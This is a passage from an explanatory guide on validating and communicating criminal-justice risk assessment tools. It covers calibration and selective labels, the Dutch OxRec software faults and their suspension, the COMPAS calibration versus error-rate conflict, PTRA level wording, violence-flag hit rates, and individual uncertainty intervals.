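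If the county labels anyone at 30% or above "high risk", this correction reduces the number of people presented to the court with that label from 300 to 100. It does not change the order of the four groups or the AUC, so recalibration cannot correct the weights in a tool that gives too much weight to one fact and too little to another.

The last step is to repeat the whole check on a fixed schedule, as the Partnership on AI's call for audits after adoption implies, and sooner if the law, police practice or the software changes.

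### What the count leaves out

The county counted arrests only among people judges had released. Nobody can observe whether a detained person would have been arrested if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose the tool gave 200 people a 55% chance of arrest, and judges released 100 of them and detained the other 100. Police arrested 38 of those released. If judges had released all 200, the arrest rate would have been between 19% (if none of the detained people were arrested) and 69% (if all of them were). The tool's 55% is within that range, so the table above does not prove that the tool was wrong about the whole group.

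When judges decide whom to detain, they may consider facts the tool does not record, such as a threat against a witness, or a new job and a supportive family. The people they release are therefore probably safer than the people they detain with the same score. If a county lowered its figure from 55% to 40% on this evidence and released more people as a result, police might arrest more of them than the county expected.

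If a court assigns cases to judges by rota, the county can separately check outcomes for defendants released by the most lenient judges, because this group most closely resembles all defendants. Even these judges detain some people, so the evidence is more complete but still doesn't cover everyone.

A change in release policy also distorts the comparison. If a high score leads to supervision, and supervision prevents some arrests, the tool will appear to have overestimated risk even though its estimate was sound. Supervision can also raise the number of recorded violations, because an officer who sees someone every week notices more of them. Staff should record each person's conditions of release and the date of any new policy, so that they can compare outcomes before and after the change instead of pooling them.

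Calibration tests also cannot reveal the gap between arrests and crime. Suppose 20% of released people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, but police arrest half of the offenders in the first and a quarter in the second. The arrest rates are then 10% and 5%, and a tool that predicts exactly those rates passes every test described here. The difference between its predictions reflects policing, but a judge who reads them as forecasts of behaviour will think that people from the first neighbourhood are twice as likely to offend.

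### The Dutch tool that was wrong from its first day

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that very few validation studies report calibration, citing a 2022 systematic review by Fazel and colleagues of nine instruments used at sentencing. The AUCs in that review ranged from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82, and from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. Researchers probably neglect calibration partly because they can calculate an AUC from scores alone, while a calibration check needs a stated probability.

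Seena Fazel also helped develop OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool. OxRec had a calibration check before Dutch probation services adopted it, but it still gave wrong probabilities for about seven years.

Three Dutch probation organisations advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and convicted people. Their staff had to complete OxRec, a risk assessment tool, for every advisory report. The justice inspectorate examined this practice between January and October 2025. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), counts more than 43,500 uses a year in 2023 and 2024. OxRec uses 13 facts about a person to calculate the chance of any new offence and of a new violent offence, within one year and within two. It also attaches a label, which for any new offence within two years is "low" under 30%, "medium" from 30% to 49%, and "high" at 50% or more.

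Researchers at Oxford derived the weights from 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Before the launch in 2018, the developers tested the tool on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. It ranked them less well than it ranked the Swedes (an AUC of 0.68 against 0.75) and greatly overestimated their risk. The developers then multiplied everyone's prediction by a constant, the same correction as in the invented county. This lowered the average prediction to the Dutch level but didn't change the weights derived from the Swedish data.

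This explains a disagreement that followed the report. The Inspectorate criticised the tool's dependence on Swedish data that were 16 to 24 years old. In NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), Fazel called it incorrect to say that the tool relies on those data, since his team had revised it for the Dutch population. Fazel is right about the overall level of the predictions, but the weight given to each fact still depends on the Swedish data, as the Inspectorate said. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* also found that 11 of the 13 facts were defined differently in the Swedish data and in Dutch practice. For example, the Swedish data counted people as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch probation staff also counted volunteering and caring for children.

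The probation services then built the tool into their own software, with three faults:

- The software applied the formula for prisoners to people who had not been in prison, and the other formula to prisoners. Prisoners' estimates came out too low and everyone else's too high.
- It treated prisoners who had served less than six months as if they had never been in prison. Because of the swap, these people got the right formula by accident.
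- For the chance of any new offence, it gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of the published 0.571, which made the risk of drug users too low. In a model of this type, that would turn a 40% estimate into about 38%.

The swap mattered because the two groups reoffend at different rates. EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026) reported that nearly half of former prisoners come back into contact with the justice system within two years, compared with about 34% of people given community service or probation supervision.

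A validation that compared only the totals could have missed the swap. Suppose that 500 former prisoners have a true reoffending rate of 48% and 500 other people have a true rate of 34%. A tool with the two formulas swapped would predict 170 reoffenders among the former prisoners and 240 among the others, when the actual numbers would be 240 and 170. Both totals are 410, so the observed-to-expected ratio would be 1, and only separate counts for each group would show the error.

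A programmer could have caught the fault without waiting two years for outcomes, by using the public formula to work through a few cases by hand and comparing the answers with the software's. The Inspectorate found that there had been too few software tests to detect the fault and no periodic validation after 2018. The check before launch had tested the developers' model, but the fault arose afterwards, in a system that Fazel says his team did not help build.

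### How many Dutch assessments were wrong?

Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) puts the share of recommendations with a wrongly assessed risk at about a quarter. The full report gives a lower figure, which counts combinations of answers rather than recommendations. Investigators listed every possible combination, more than 2.9 million, and ran each one through both the intended calculation and the software's. The risk category for any new offence differed in 21% of combinations, with the software's category too low in 14% and too high in 7%. The category for violent offences differed in about 6%. The software's risk percentages were always at least slightly off.

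The simulation gives a very rare combination of answers as much weight as a common one, so multiplying 21% by 43,500 does not give a sound estimate of how many people a year got the wrong label. Half of the imaginary people in the simulation have a severe mental illness, but Fazel told NL Times that no more than 3% of people in comparable samples do. The illness matters here because the Dutch version leaves it out and treats everyone as free of it, so people who have it get estimates that are too low.

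The same problem affects the finding that the software usually underestimated risk, giving too low a chance of any new offence in 75% of combinations. Three of OxRec's four answers for time in custody are six months or more, so three quarters of the simulated people had served terms long enough for the swapped formula to underestimate their risk. If most people in real probation reports had spent little or no time in custody, overestimates may have been more common in practice than in the simulation.

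Part of the measured error also came from a deliberate choice. The original tool includes a question about migration background, which the Dutch services left out because using it would have been direct ethnic discrimination. The software instead gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, since 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. The simulation counts the resulting difference as a deviation from the intended calculation. The Inspectorate objects that filling in an average works for a whole population but misstates each individual's risk, and that the services should have re-estimated all the weights without migration background.

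Fazel's own simulation of 100,000 people found an average difference of about 1 percent, and he told NL Times that the Inspectorate had overstated the effect. But errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average. In the Inspectorate's simulation, the underestimates averaged 4.9 points and the overestimates 6.2, with some errors above 15, but the net difference was only about 2 points. To learn how many real people got the wrong category, someone would have to run the correct formula on the answers in the probation services' files. This may well be possible, since the Inspectorate notes that the services could have used the data collected since 2018 to retrain the tool.

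### Staff trust and the suspension

Probation officers were supposed to form their own view first and then check it against OxRec. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the training partly worked against this. A training podcast told officers that their own judgment was as reliable as a coin toss. It also suggested that officers who thought a risk was medium when the tool rated it low could check whether the percentage was a point or two from the boundary, and adjust accordingly. The software displayed the result immediately before prompting officers for their final judgment, and automatically copied the percentage and label into the report.

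Officers agreed with the tool's category in 78% of cases. That figure alone does not show how much they relied on the tool, because two independent assessments would often agree anyway. The Inspectorate's interviews with officers provide more direct evidence, although it interviewed only five. These officers gave OxRec as much weight as their own estimate and said it left them with less to think through and justify. In doubtful cases it could be decisive. Some also said they could depart from it and still had to justify their assessment in full.

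Officers had little chance of noticing the faults. OxRec is an interpretable model with published weights, but officers could not see the weights on their screens and were not trained well enough in how the tool worked to know when to doubt it. An officer who saw a surprisingly low score for a man who had just served a long sentence could not trace the reason. The error could be found from the published weights, but for seven years no one with the time and skill looked for it.

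The Inspectorate also objected to two inputs, neighbourhood score and income, as likely stand-ins for ethnicity. The legal scholar Gijs van Dijck had warned about the neighbourhood score in 2020. The probation services replied that the score changed the estimate by only 0 to 2% on average. Such a small effect weakens their case for keeping it, because the Dutch human rights institute's standards allow such an input only if it substantially improves the predictions.

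The Inspectorate told the probation services of its first findings in July 2025. The services corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report appeared. The State Secretary said in the government's response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), that officers would continue to assess risk with their structured questionnaire and that colleagues would review one another's work in place of the tool.

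No one knows whether the errors changed any sentence. The ministry says it cannot reconstruct what officers would have advised with the right figures. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) quotes the probation director, Jessica Westerik, who could not rule out early releases or longer sentences but thought them very unlikely. In Coenradie and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (2026), parliamentary questions and answers from March, the new State Secretary said there was no known case of a person demonstrably punished too harshly because of the tool, but this is weak reassurance if nobody can redo the assessments.

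The services intend to bring OxRec back once they have fully verified the software and made the other improvements. The tool is "in development" and the Dutch validation is being repeated, according to the government's Algorithm Register entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, last changed on 16 February 2026. The ministry expected to report to parliament on progress in autumn 2026.

The suspension does not cover three older point scores that the services use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The Inspectorate found no software faults in them. But a Dutch study of one, the STATIC-99R, measured only how well it ranks men by risk (an AUC of 0.74), so nobody has shown that Dutch men labelled "high" reoffend at the rate the label implies. The services had no record of any Dutch validation of the other two.

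### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Subgroup checks raise the question of what it means for a tool to treat two groups equally, which better software cannot settle. This question was central to the dispute over COMPAS. Angwin and colleagues found that COMPAS made mistakes about Black and white defendants at roughly the same overall rate but in opposite directions. It more often wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk, and more often gave low ratings to white defendants who went on to reoffend. Northpointe, which developed the tool, disputed the analysis. Defenders of COMPAS argued for a different standard, under which a score is fair if it means the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race.

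Both sides could be right about the same tool. Another invented tool, for example, has only two labels. In both groups, 60% of people labelled "high" and 20% of people labelled "low" are rearrested, so the tool is perfectly calibrated for each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labelled high | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high and rearrested | 300 | 180 |
| Labelled low | 500 | 700 |
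| Labelled low and rearrested | 100 | 140 |
| Base rate | 40% | 32% |
| False positive rate: share of those not rearrested who were labelled high | 200 of 600 = 33% | 120 of 680 = 18% |
| False negative rate: share of those rearrested who were labelled low | 100 of 400 = 25% | 140 of 320 = 44% |

Among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are almost twice as likely to have been labeled "high" as those in group B. This happens even though everyone's predicted probability is correct, because group A has more people with a 60% probability of rearrest. Four in ten of those people are not rearrested, so group A has more false positives.

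The general rule follows from counting. Let *r* be the base rate, *v* the share of "high" labels that prove right, and *t* the share of rearrested people whom the tool labelled high. In a group of *N* people, the correct "high" labels number *N* × *r* × *t*. The wrong ones number (1 − *v*) / *v* times as many. Dividing the wrong ones by the *N* × (1 − *r*) people who were not rearrested gives:

False positive rate = r / (1 − r) × (1 − v) / v × t

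The false positive rate is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.33 for group A and 0.471 × 0.667 × 0.5625 = 0.18 for group B. If a "high" label is equally reliable in both groups, *v* is the same. Because the base rates differ, the false positive rates can then be equal only if *t* differs, which means the tool misses a larger share of future arrests in one group than in the other. The groups can have the same *v*, *t* and false positive rate only if their base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes.

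A county could make the false positive rates match by relabeling 235 randomly chosen "high" people in group A as "low", which would bring that group's rate down to 18%. But 141 of those 235 will be rearrested. The "low" label would then mean a 33% chance of rearrest in group A and still 20% in group B, and the tool would miss 60% of future arrests in group A, compared with 44% in group B. To read the label correctly, a judge would have to know the defendant's group.

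Calibration within each group is the better criterion if the purpose is only to tell a judge what a score means. A judge who reads "60%" needs that probability to be accurate for the defendant in court. But a calibrated score can still place more of the burden of mistakes on one group, and Angwin and colleagues were right to measure that burden. A court can reduce it by changing how it responds to a "high" label. Two hundred false alarms in group A do far less harm if the label leads to a reminder and a lift to court than if it leads to detention.

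COMPAS shows why a risk assessment tool should state the probability that courts are meant to rely on. Only 20% of the people it predicted would commit a violent crime did so. The label was wrong four times in five if it meant that a person would commit a violent crime, but it could have been accurate if it meant that the person had a 20% chance of doing so.

The base rates are arrest rates, so part of the gap between 40% and 32% may come from policing, and moving people from one label to another will not correct that.

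## Wording the result so that it is read correctly

A well-calibrated tool can still mislead a judge who sees only a label and has to guess the probability it represents. The Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA) sorts defendants in the federal courts into five levels, and almost any natural guess at the probability for level 5 is too high.

### What the top level means

The Partnership on AI reported that 35% of people at level 5 missed court or were rearrested, a figure it took from *Layers of Bias* (Eckhouse, Lum and colleagues, 2018). Part of the figure's description seems to have been lost in citation. *The Development of an Actuarial Risk Assessment Instrument for U.S. Pretrial Services* (Lowenkamp and Whetzel, 2009), which introduced the tool, gives the same number but also counts people who lost their release for breaking its conditions. Without them, the failure rate at level 5 was 20%.

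Later data show the same gap. In *Revalidating the Federal Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (PTRA)*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and Hicks followed 85,369 released defendants and found rates of 36.1% and 19.8% at level 5. In *Revising the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA)*, Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp reported each outcome separately for 114,827 people.

| Level | What a reader might assume | Any failure, including revoked release | Any new arrest | Missed court | Violent arrest |
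|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–20% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 21–40% | 12.4% | 6.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 41–60% | 21.6% | 10.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 61–80% | 30.9% | 14.9% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 81–100% | 36.6% | 17.4% | 4.2% | 3.6% |

A judge concerned about violence who read level 5 as "at least 80%" would overestimate the observed rate of violent arrests by a factor of more than 20. The level is still informative, since violent arrests were about seven times as common at level 5 as at level 1, but a judge couldn't learn the rate or this comparison from the words "level 5" alone.

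The levels are also uneven, with level 1 covering scores from 0 to 4 and level 2 covering only 5 and 6. The developers drew the boundaries partly by looking at the data. Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp found that most neighbouring scores differ in their overall failure rate, and suggested reporting the score itself or adding levels. Either change would suit the overall rate better than the rates for violence or missed court dates, where neighbouring scores barely differ and a finer scale would imply distinctions that the data do not support.

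The Partnership on AI noted that the highest category in Colorado's pretrial tool, which covers scores from 51 to 82, had a "public safety rate" of 58% and a "court appearance rate" of 51%. Both are success rates, so 49% of the group missed court, about twelve times the federal rate at level 5. Federal and state courts release different people and may count missed hearings differently. Even so, a lawyer who works in both could not tell from the words "highest risk" how much the two groups' rates differ.

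### Five ways to state one risk

The chance of a new arrest at PTRA level 5 can appear on a report in at least five forms. One is a natural frequency, which is a count of people out of a stated group.

| Format | Wording | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Category | "Level 5 of 5" | The reader supplies a probability, usually too high |
| Percentage | "17% chance of a new arrest" | The reader does not know which people or what period the figure comes from |
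| Natural frequency | "Of 100 released people at this level, police arrested 17" | The reader pictures the 17 and forgets the 83 |
| Rank | "At a higher level than 95% of released defendants" | The reader takes 95% for the probability |
| Chance of success | "83% had no new arrest" | Under a "high risk" heading, the reader takes 83% for the risk |

A rank also depends on the comparison group. The average PTRA score was 8.75 for detained defendants and 6.13 for released ones, so a level 5 defendant stands out less among everyone assessed than among released defendants alone. Many reports combine formats. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, a summary of research on how jurors see a defendant's risk of violence, notes that statistical scales produce a number that may come with a category.

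Whether a result is worded as the chance of success or of failure seems likely to matter. Lowenkamp and Whetzel put the odds of success for people at level 5 at 4 to 1, counting missed court dates and new arrests as failures. Judges had released everyone in that sample, but pretrial officers, working before the tool existed, had recommended release for only 13% of the people at level 5. The officers might have recommended release more often if they had seen "4 to 1 in favour".

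### Experiments with court staff

The available experiments give little support to that hope. In *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023) gave written cases to 246 people who work in pretrial courts. They varied whether the report stated the chance of success or failure, whether it used a probability or a frequency, and whether the defendant was low or high risk, and Black or white. The study's abstract, *Pretrial risk assessment, risk communication, and racial bias*, reports that neither the framing nor the format changed release recommendations. Participants were more likely to attach conditions to release when the risk was high, but only for white defendants.

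*Risk Perception and Risk Communication* describes a similar experiment with 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Each read a case that gave the risk as 30%, 40%, 50% or a range from 30% to 50%. The presentation made no difference to their decisions. Participants interpreted the number in their own way or made up their own criteria for risk. Rodriguez, in a student account of what appears to be the same project, adds that many participants considered risk but seldom mentioned the values when explaining their decisions.

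Both studies could have missed modest effects, such as a wording that changed one decision in twenty. If half of the 246 participants read each wording, and about half of them chose a given recommendation, chance could produce a gap of about 12 percentage points between the groups. With 298 people spread evenly over four versions, the gap between any two versions could be about 16 points by chance.

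More importantly, both experiments measured decisions rather than understanding. A judge may understand "17 of 100" much better than "level 5" and still choose the same conditions of release, perhaps because the charge matters more to that judge than the score. McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues designed an experiment that measures the two separately. They gave judges and probation officers a case about a young person with a risk label, and asked both what probability of reoffending the label implied and whether they would order confinement. They expected the label to affect the estimated probability, which would in turn affect the decision about confinement. A court that wants to know whether its wording works needs answers to both questions.

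### A violence flag that is right one time in nine

Labels mislead most when the event is rare. Suppose that a tool puts a "high violence risk" flag on some defendants, and that police will arrest 3% of all released defendants for a violent offence. The flag catches 40% of those people and wrongly marks 10% of everyone else. In a group of 1,000, the numbers are:

| | Violent arrest | No violent arrest | Total |
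|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 12 | 97 | 109 |
| No flag | 18 | 873 | 891 |
| All | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Of the 109 people with the flag, 12 have a violent arrest. This share, 11%, is called the positive predictive value, or hit rate. The other 97 flags are false, about eight for every correct one. Describing them as "10% of people without a violent arrest" makes the errors look small because that group contains 970 people.

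The flag is still informative. People without it have a rate of 2%, so flagged people have more than five times the risk. Both comparisons are correct, and a judge who hears only one will misjudge the defendant's risk.

### How much could a better tool help?

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, worked out how good a tool would have to be to raise the hit rate. The likelihood ratio divides the share of future violent arrests that the tool flags by the share of everyone else that it flags. For the invented flag it is 40% / 10% = 4. With *π* for the base rate and *LR* for the likelihood ratio:

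Hit rate = 1 / (1 + (1 − π) / π × 1 / LR)

If the tool still catches 12 of the 30 people, a higher ratio means fewer false flags.

| Likelihood ratio | False flags among 970 people | Hit rate at a 3% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97 | 11% |
| 8 | about 49 | 20% |
| 16 | about 24 | 33% |
| 32 | about 12 | 50% |

For half of its flags to be correct, the tool would have to eliminate seven in eight of its false flags while still catching everyone it catches now. At a base rate of 1%, its true positive rate would have to be 99 times its false positive rate. Recalibration does not help, because it leaves people in the same order, so the tool can still flag only the same people.

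Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios of about 2 to 6. His direct evidence is the COMPAS data from Broward County, where the "high" label for violence had a ratio of 4.3, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 5.8. The label was right 47% of the time there. But the base rate was 17.3%, under a broader definition of violence and a longer follow-up than most pretrial tools use. At a base rate of 3%, a label with the same ratio would be right 12% of the time.

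One dataset is weak evidence for a claim about all tools, but the federal figures support the same conclusion. The rate of violent arrest rises from 1.54% to 3.61% at level 5 of the PTRA, a ratio of about 2.4. The PTRA's developers did not build it to predict violence, so a specialised tool might do better. A court could also raise the ratio by flagging only the most extreme scores, but it would then miss most of the people who go on to be violent.

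The arithmetic is sound, but some conclusions drawn from it are open to challenge. The base rates come from people whom judges released, and detained people may be more dangerous. A higher base rate would lower the ratio that a tool needs, so this weakens Pollanen's case, although he says it makes his analysis conservative. His better reply is that even if the base rate doubled to 6%, a tool would still need a ratio of about 16, well above any he found.

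Pollanen also compares hit rates with standards of proof. The federal bail statute requires "clear and convincing evidence" that a defendant is dangerous, and federal judges in one survey put that standard at about 75% on average. He offers this only as an analogy, and it is a loose one. A judge can be 75% sure that a defendant poses a 20% risk of violence, and the law does not specify whether a 20% risk is enough.

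The formula also applies to a judge who predicts violence without a tool. The judge faces the same 3% base rate and needs the same ratio of 32 to be right half the time. Abandoning the tool would therefore not remove the problem, and the argument counts against detaining people on any confident prediction of rare violence.

Pollanen also argues that heavy policing lowers the best hit rate a tool can achieve. If police stop people in one neighbourhood more often, residents who will never be violent accumulate more of the arrests and charges that the tool counts. In his worked example, two groups have the same rate of violence, but the tool's flag is right 64% of the time in the less policed group and 11% in the other. The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size depends on invented inputs, including a likelihood ratio of 57 for the less policed group, which no real tool approaches.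 In the Broward data, he found a false positive rate of 14.2% for Black defendants and 4.9% for white defendants, but a difference in base rates could also produce such a gap, so the data do not isolate the effect of policing.

### False precision and hidden cut-offs

One objection to replacing "high risk" with "11%" is that the number looks more exact than it is, whereas the phrase sounds approximate. A reader may take the number as a measurement of this defendant, when it describes a group of people with similar records and could be off by several points.

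A label such as "high" depends on the same uncertain number as a percentage, plus a decision about where "high" begins, but it hides the uncertainty from the reader. In OxRec, a change from 29% to 30% turned "low" into "medium". Labels also correspond to different rates in different tools. COMPAS's "high" label for violence was right 47% of the time in Broward County, while 3.6% of federal defendants at PTRA level 5 had a violent arrest.

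Choosing a cut-off means deciding how many people to detain or supervise needlessly for each arrest prevented. If a court detains everyone whose risk is above *t*, it accepts up to (1 − *t*) / *t* needless detentions for each violent arrest prevented. The limit is one at a cut-off of 50%, four at 20% and nine at 10%. Detaining all 109 people with the invented flag would mean 97 needless detentions to prevent 12 arrests, or about eight for each. Even this ratio assumes that detention prevents the arrests rather than postponing them.

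Statistics cannot determine what odds of success justify release. Under federal law, judges must "reasonably assure" that a defendant will return to court and that the community will be safe. Lowenkamp and Whetzel asked whether that meant odds of success of 49 to 1, as at level 1, or 4 to 1, as at level 5. They argued for accepting more risk, given that the person has not been convicted. If a tool reports the odds, people who disagree can dispute openly which odds are acceptable, which they cannot do if it reports only a label chosen by the developer.

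The cut-off can also affect fairness. *Getting specific about empirically defining bias* points out that a tool's fairness can look very different once its scores are turned into categories. A validation should therefore test the categories that the judge sees as well as the scores. The labels may also affect who is detained. In Cook County, Illinois, more releases of people labelled low risk were offset by high detention rates for those labelled high risk, according to The Appeal's *How a tool to help judges may be leading them astray*.

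A label is still useful for sorting work, such as deciding who gets a phone call before a hearing. If a court keeps one, the report should print the number beside it and name the body that chose the cut-off.

### A model report page

A judge has little time to read an assessment's result. New York City brings people held in custody before a judge within 24 hours of arrest. ideas42's *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021) describes how the group used behavioural science to help the city design an assessment that judges would use.

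Pollanen proposes a warning box for violence flags. It would state that the flag is right about 1 time in 9, that preventing one violent offence would mean detaining nine flagged people, and that these odds are well below "more likely than not". This is far more specific than the general cautions *Loomis* requires. However, the box leaves out the 2% rate for people without the flag, so a judge could conclude that the flag means nothing. It also uses typical values where a court should use its own count.

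The page below corrects both faults, using the invented county's figures. Separate pages in the same layout would cover missed court dates and any new arrest.

| Part of the page | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Will police arrest this person for a violent felony within six months of release? |
| Result | Violence flag: present |
| People with this result | Of 109 people released here with the flag, police arrested 12 for a violent felony and did not arrest 97. That is about 11 in 100. |
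| People without the flag | Police arrested 18 of 891, or about 2 in 100. |
| Uncertainty | Allowing for chance, the rate for people with the flag could be between 6 and 18 in 100. |
| Facts behind the result | Each fact that added points, with the number of points, the date and the court record it came from |
| Cut-off | The flag appears at 4 points. The county's pretrial board chose this cut-off on the date shown, for the reasons in the linked minutes. |
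| Limits | The figures count arrests, not convictions. They come only from people whom judges released. They do not show whether detention or supervision would prevent an arrest. |
| Corrections | The name and telephone number of the person who can correct an entry before the hearing |

The page puts arrests and non-arrests in the same sentence, so that readers see the 12 and the 97 together. It has no coloured dial or red banner, because a colour is another label with a hidden cut-off. If local rules attach a recommendation to the flag, the recommendation should appear on a separate line with the name of the body that wrote the rule.

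### Testing the page on its readers

The court should test this page against its current one before adopting it. It can randomly give half of a group of judges, lawyers and pretrial officers a report marked only "high violence risk", and the other half the model page for the same case. Everyone then answers the same questions without help:

1. Of 100 released people with this result, about how many will police arrest for a violent felony? (About 11. The court might accept 6 to 18.)
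2. How many of 100 people without the flag? (About 2.)
3. Is this defendant more likely than not to have a violent arrest? (No.)
4. Does the figure count arrests, convictions or crimes? (Arrests.)
5. In a county with half as much violence, a flag of the same quality goes up. Is it right more often, less often or equally often? (Less often, about 6 times in 100.)
6. What would you decide in this case, and why?

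The first four answers are printed on the model page or follow directly from it, so a wrong answer points to a fault in the layout or wording. People with only the label have to guess, and their guesses show the court how its own staff interpret "high". The fifth question tests whether readers understand why a rare event makes a flag less reliable. The sixth has no correct answer, but it shows whether readers who estimate the risk more accurately make different decisions. Given what Zottola and colleagues found, the court should name a Black defendant in half of the files and a white defendant in the other half.

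If 60% of readers answered the first question correctly with the old report and 80% with the new one, the court would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few counties can spare 160 judges, lawyers and officers, so a state court administration could run the test for all of them. If readers fail, the administration should revise the page and test it on new people, since those who took the first test will have learned the answers.

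## Stating how uncertain a prediction is for one person

The uncertainty line on the model page gives a range for the rate among 109 people with the same flag. Requirement 5 also includes a measure of how certain the prediction is for each person. In the Partnership on AI's example, a 60% estimate could have a range of 55% to 65% or of 30% to 90%.

Both ranges can come from the same tool. Suppose a simple tool gives each defendant the rearrest rate of past defendants with the same record. If police rearrested 222 of 370 such people, the 95% interval around 60% runs from 55% to 65%. If they rearrested 6 of 10, resampling those ten cases gives an interval of 30% to 90%. Both defendants' reports would show 60%, although the estimate is much less certain for the defendant with the rarer record.

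### Four meanings of "confidence"

Sample size accounts for only one kind of uncertainty. A vendor, a statistician and a judge may each mean something different by "confidence" in a 60% prediction.

| Meaning | Example for a man given 60% | What would reduce the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The probability itself | Police will rearrest about 60 of 100 people like him | Facts about him that the tool does not use |
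| Sampling error | A tool built on a fresh sample might give him 55% or 65% | More records |
| Disagreement between models | An equally accurate formula gives him 45% | A good reason to prefer one formula |
| Doubt about the data | His file contains a false entry, or arrests are a poor measure of crime | Checking the file, or a second source of data |

More records reduce sampling error but do not make the outcome more certain. Data on a million people might establish that a man's chance of rearrest is exactly 60%, but nobody would know whether he will be rearrested. An estimate can also be extreme and poorly supported. If police rearrested none of ten similar people, the simple tool gives 0%, yet a true rate of 26% would produce that result about one time in twenty. A judge therefore learns very little from a report that prints "confidence: 60%" without stating whether the figure is the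 chance of rearrest or the confidence in that estimate.

### The dispute over intervals for individuals

In *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments* (2007), Hart, Michie and Cooke claimed that predictions of violence are far too imprecise to use for individuals. One of the two tools they examined, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), sorts people into nine categories. According to *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015), the VRAG data covered 608 violent offenders, of whom 192 committed another violent act during a follow-up of up to ten years. For the largest category, Hart and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 27% to 44% for the group's risk and 3% to 91% for an individual's. They called results with such wide individual margins virtually meaningless.

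Both intervals come from a standard formula that calculates the uncertainty in a proportion from a rate and a sample size. With a rate of 35%, a sample of about 116 people gives an interval of 27% to 44%, and a sample of one gives 3% to 91%. The second calculation treats the group's rate as if it came from a single person. Its result depends only on the rate, so 35% would give the same interval whether the tool was built on a hundred records or ten million.

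Hanson and Howard objected in 2010 that individual confidence intervals do not inform decision-makers about the accuracy of an assessment. A person either commits a new offence (1) or does not (0), so a range meant to contain that person's outcome must run from 0 to 1 unless the risk is very low or very high. A forecast of a 35% chance of rain has the same limitation, but few people would call it meaningless.

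The statisticians Imrey and Dawid found the arguments "seriously mistaken in many particulars". A confidence interval bounds a fixed quantity in a population, such as the share of all similar offenders who will be violent. A prediction interval bounds a future observation, such as whether a particular man will be violent. The range of 3% to 91% fits neither definition, because nobody had observed one man's risk repeatedly and his outcome can only be 0 or 1. They also noted that the same reasoning would count against medical prognosis and insurance pricing. They took no position on whether courts should use the tools.

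The question Hart and colleagues raised was better than their formula. In *Authors' reply* (2007), they pointed out that developers build the tools from data on groups, while officials use them for life-and-death decisions about individuals. This matters because a group's risk, as Imrey and Dawid themselves define it, is the average of its members' risks. In a category with a rate of 35%, every member might have a 35% chance, or half might have 10% and half 60%. The follow-up data would look the same either way, so no interval calculated from them can show how far one person's risk is from the average. A judge who knows something the tool does not record, such as recent treatment, may be able to estimate this better.

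They also claimed that the VRAG's nine categories support only three distinct levels of risk, because the group intervals overlap. But overlapping intervals don't prove that two categories have the same risk. If police rearrest 70 of 200 people in one category and 90 of 200 in the next, the intervals are 29% to 42% and 38% to 52%. These overlap, but if the two categories had the same risk, chance would produce a gap this large only about 4 times in 100.

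Courts can therefore disregard the 3% to 91% range, but they should remember that a category's rate does not measure the person in it. Better statistics cannot settle whether a court may detain someone because of what similar people did, because that is a question of principle. The Partnership on AI discusses this question as the "ecological fallacy". That term usually refers to drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages, such as county crime rates. Developers build these tools from individual records, so the term fits only loosely, but the concern is valid. In *Loomis*, the court noted that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if he has never committed a violent offence.

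### The bootstrap with ten people

For sampling error, the Partnership on AI recommends the bootstrap, which imitates the effect of collecting the data again. The ten people in the opening example are enough to show how it works:

1. Write each outcome on a slip of paper, so that six slips read "rearrested" and four read "not rearrested".
2. Draw a slip, note the result and put it back. Do this ten times. Some slips will come up more than once and others not at all.
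3. Work out the share of "rearrested" among the ten draws. It might be 50% one time and 80% the next.
4. Repeat the whole exercise 1,000 times, sort the shares, and drop the 25 lowest and the 25 highest.

The remaining shares range from 30% to 90%. For a regression-based tool, a computer draws whole records instead of slips, refits all the weights each time and stores the defendant's new probability.

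The method can fail badly for unusual people. If police rearrested none of the ten, every resample contains no rearrests, and the interval is 0% to 0%. This weakness can be harder to see in a regression, which estimates the effect of each fact from everyone who has it. A regression may give a narrow interval to a 70-year-old with six recent missed hearings even if nobody like him is in the data. Moore and colleagues want tools to report less certainty for these defendants. Because a bootstrap interval alone will not always do so, a county should print the number of similar past cases beside it.

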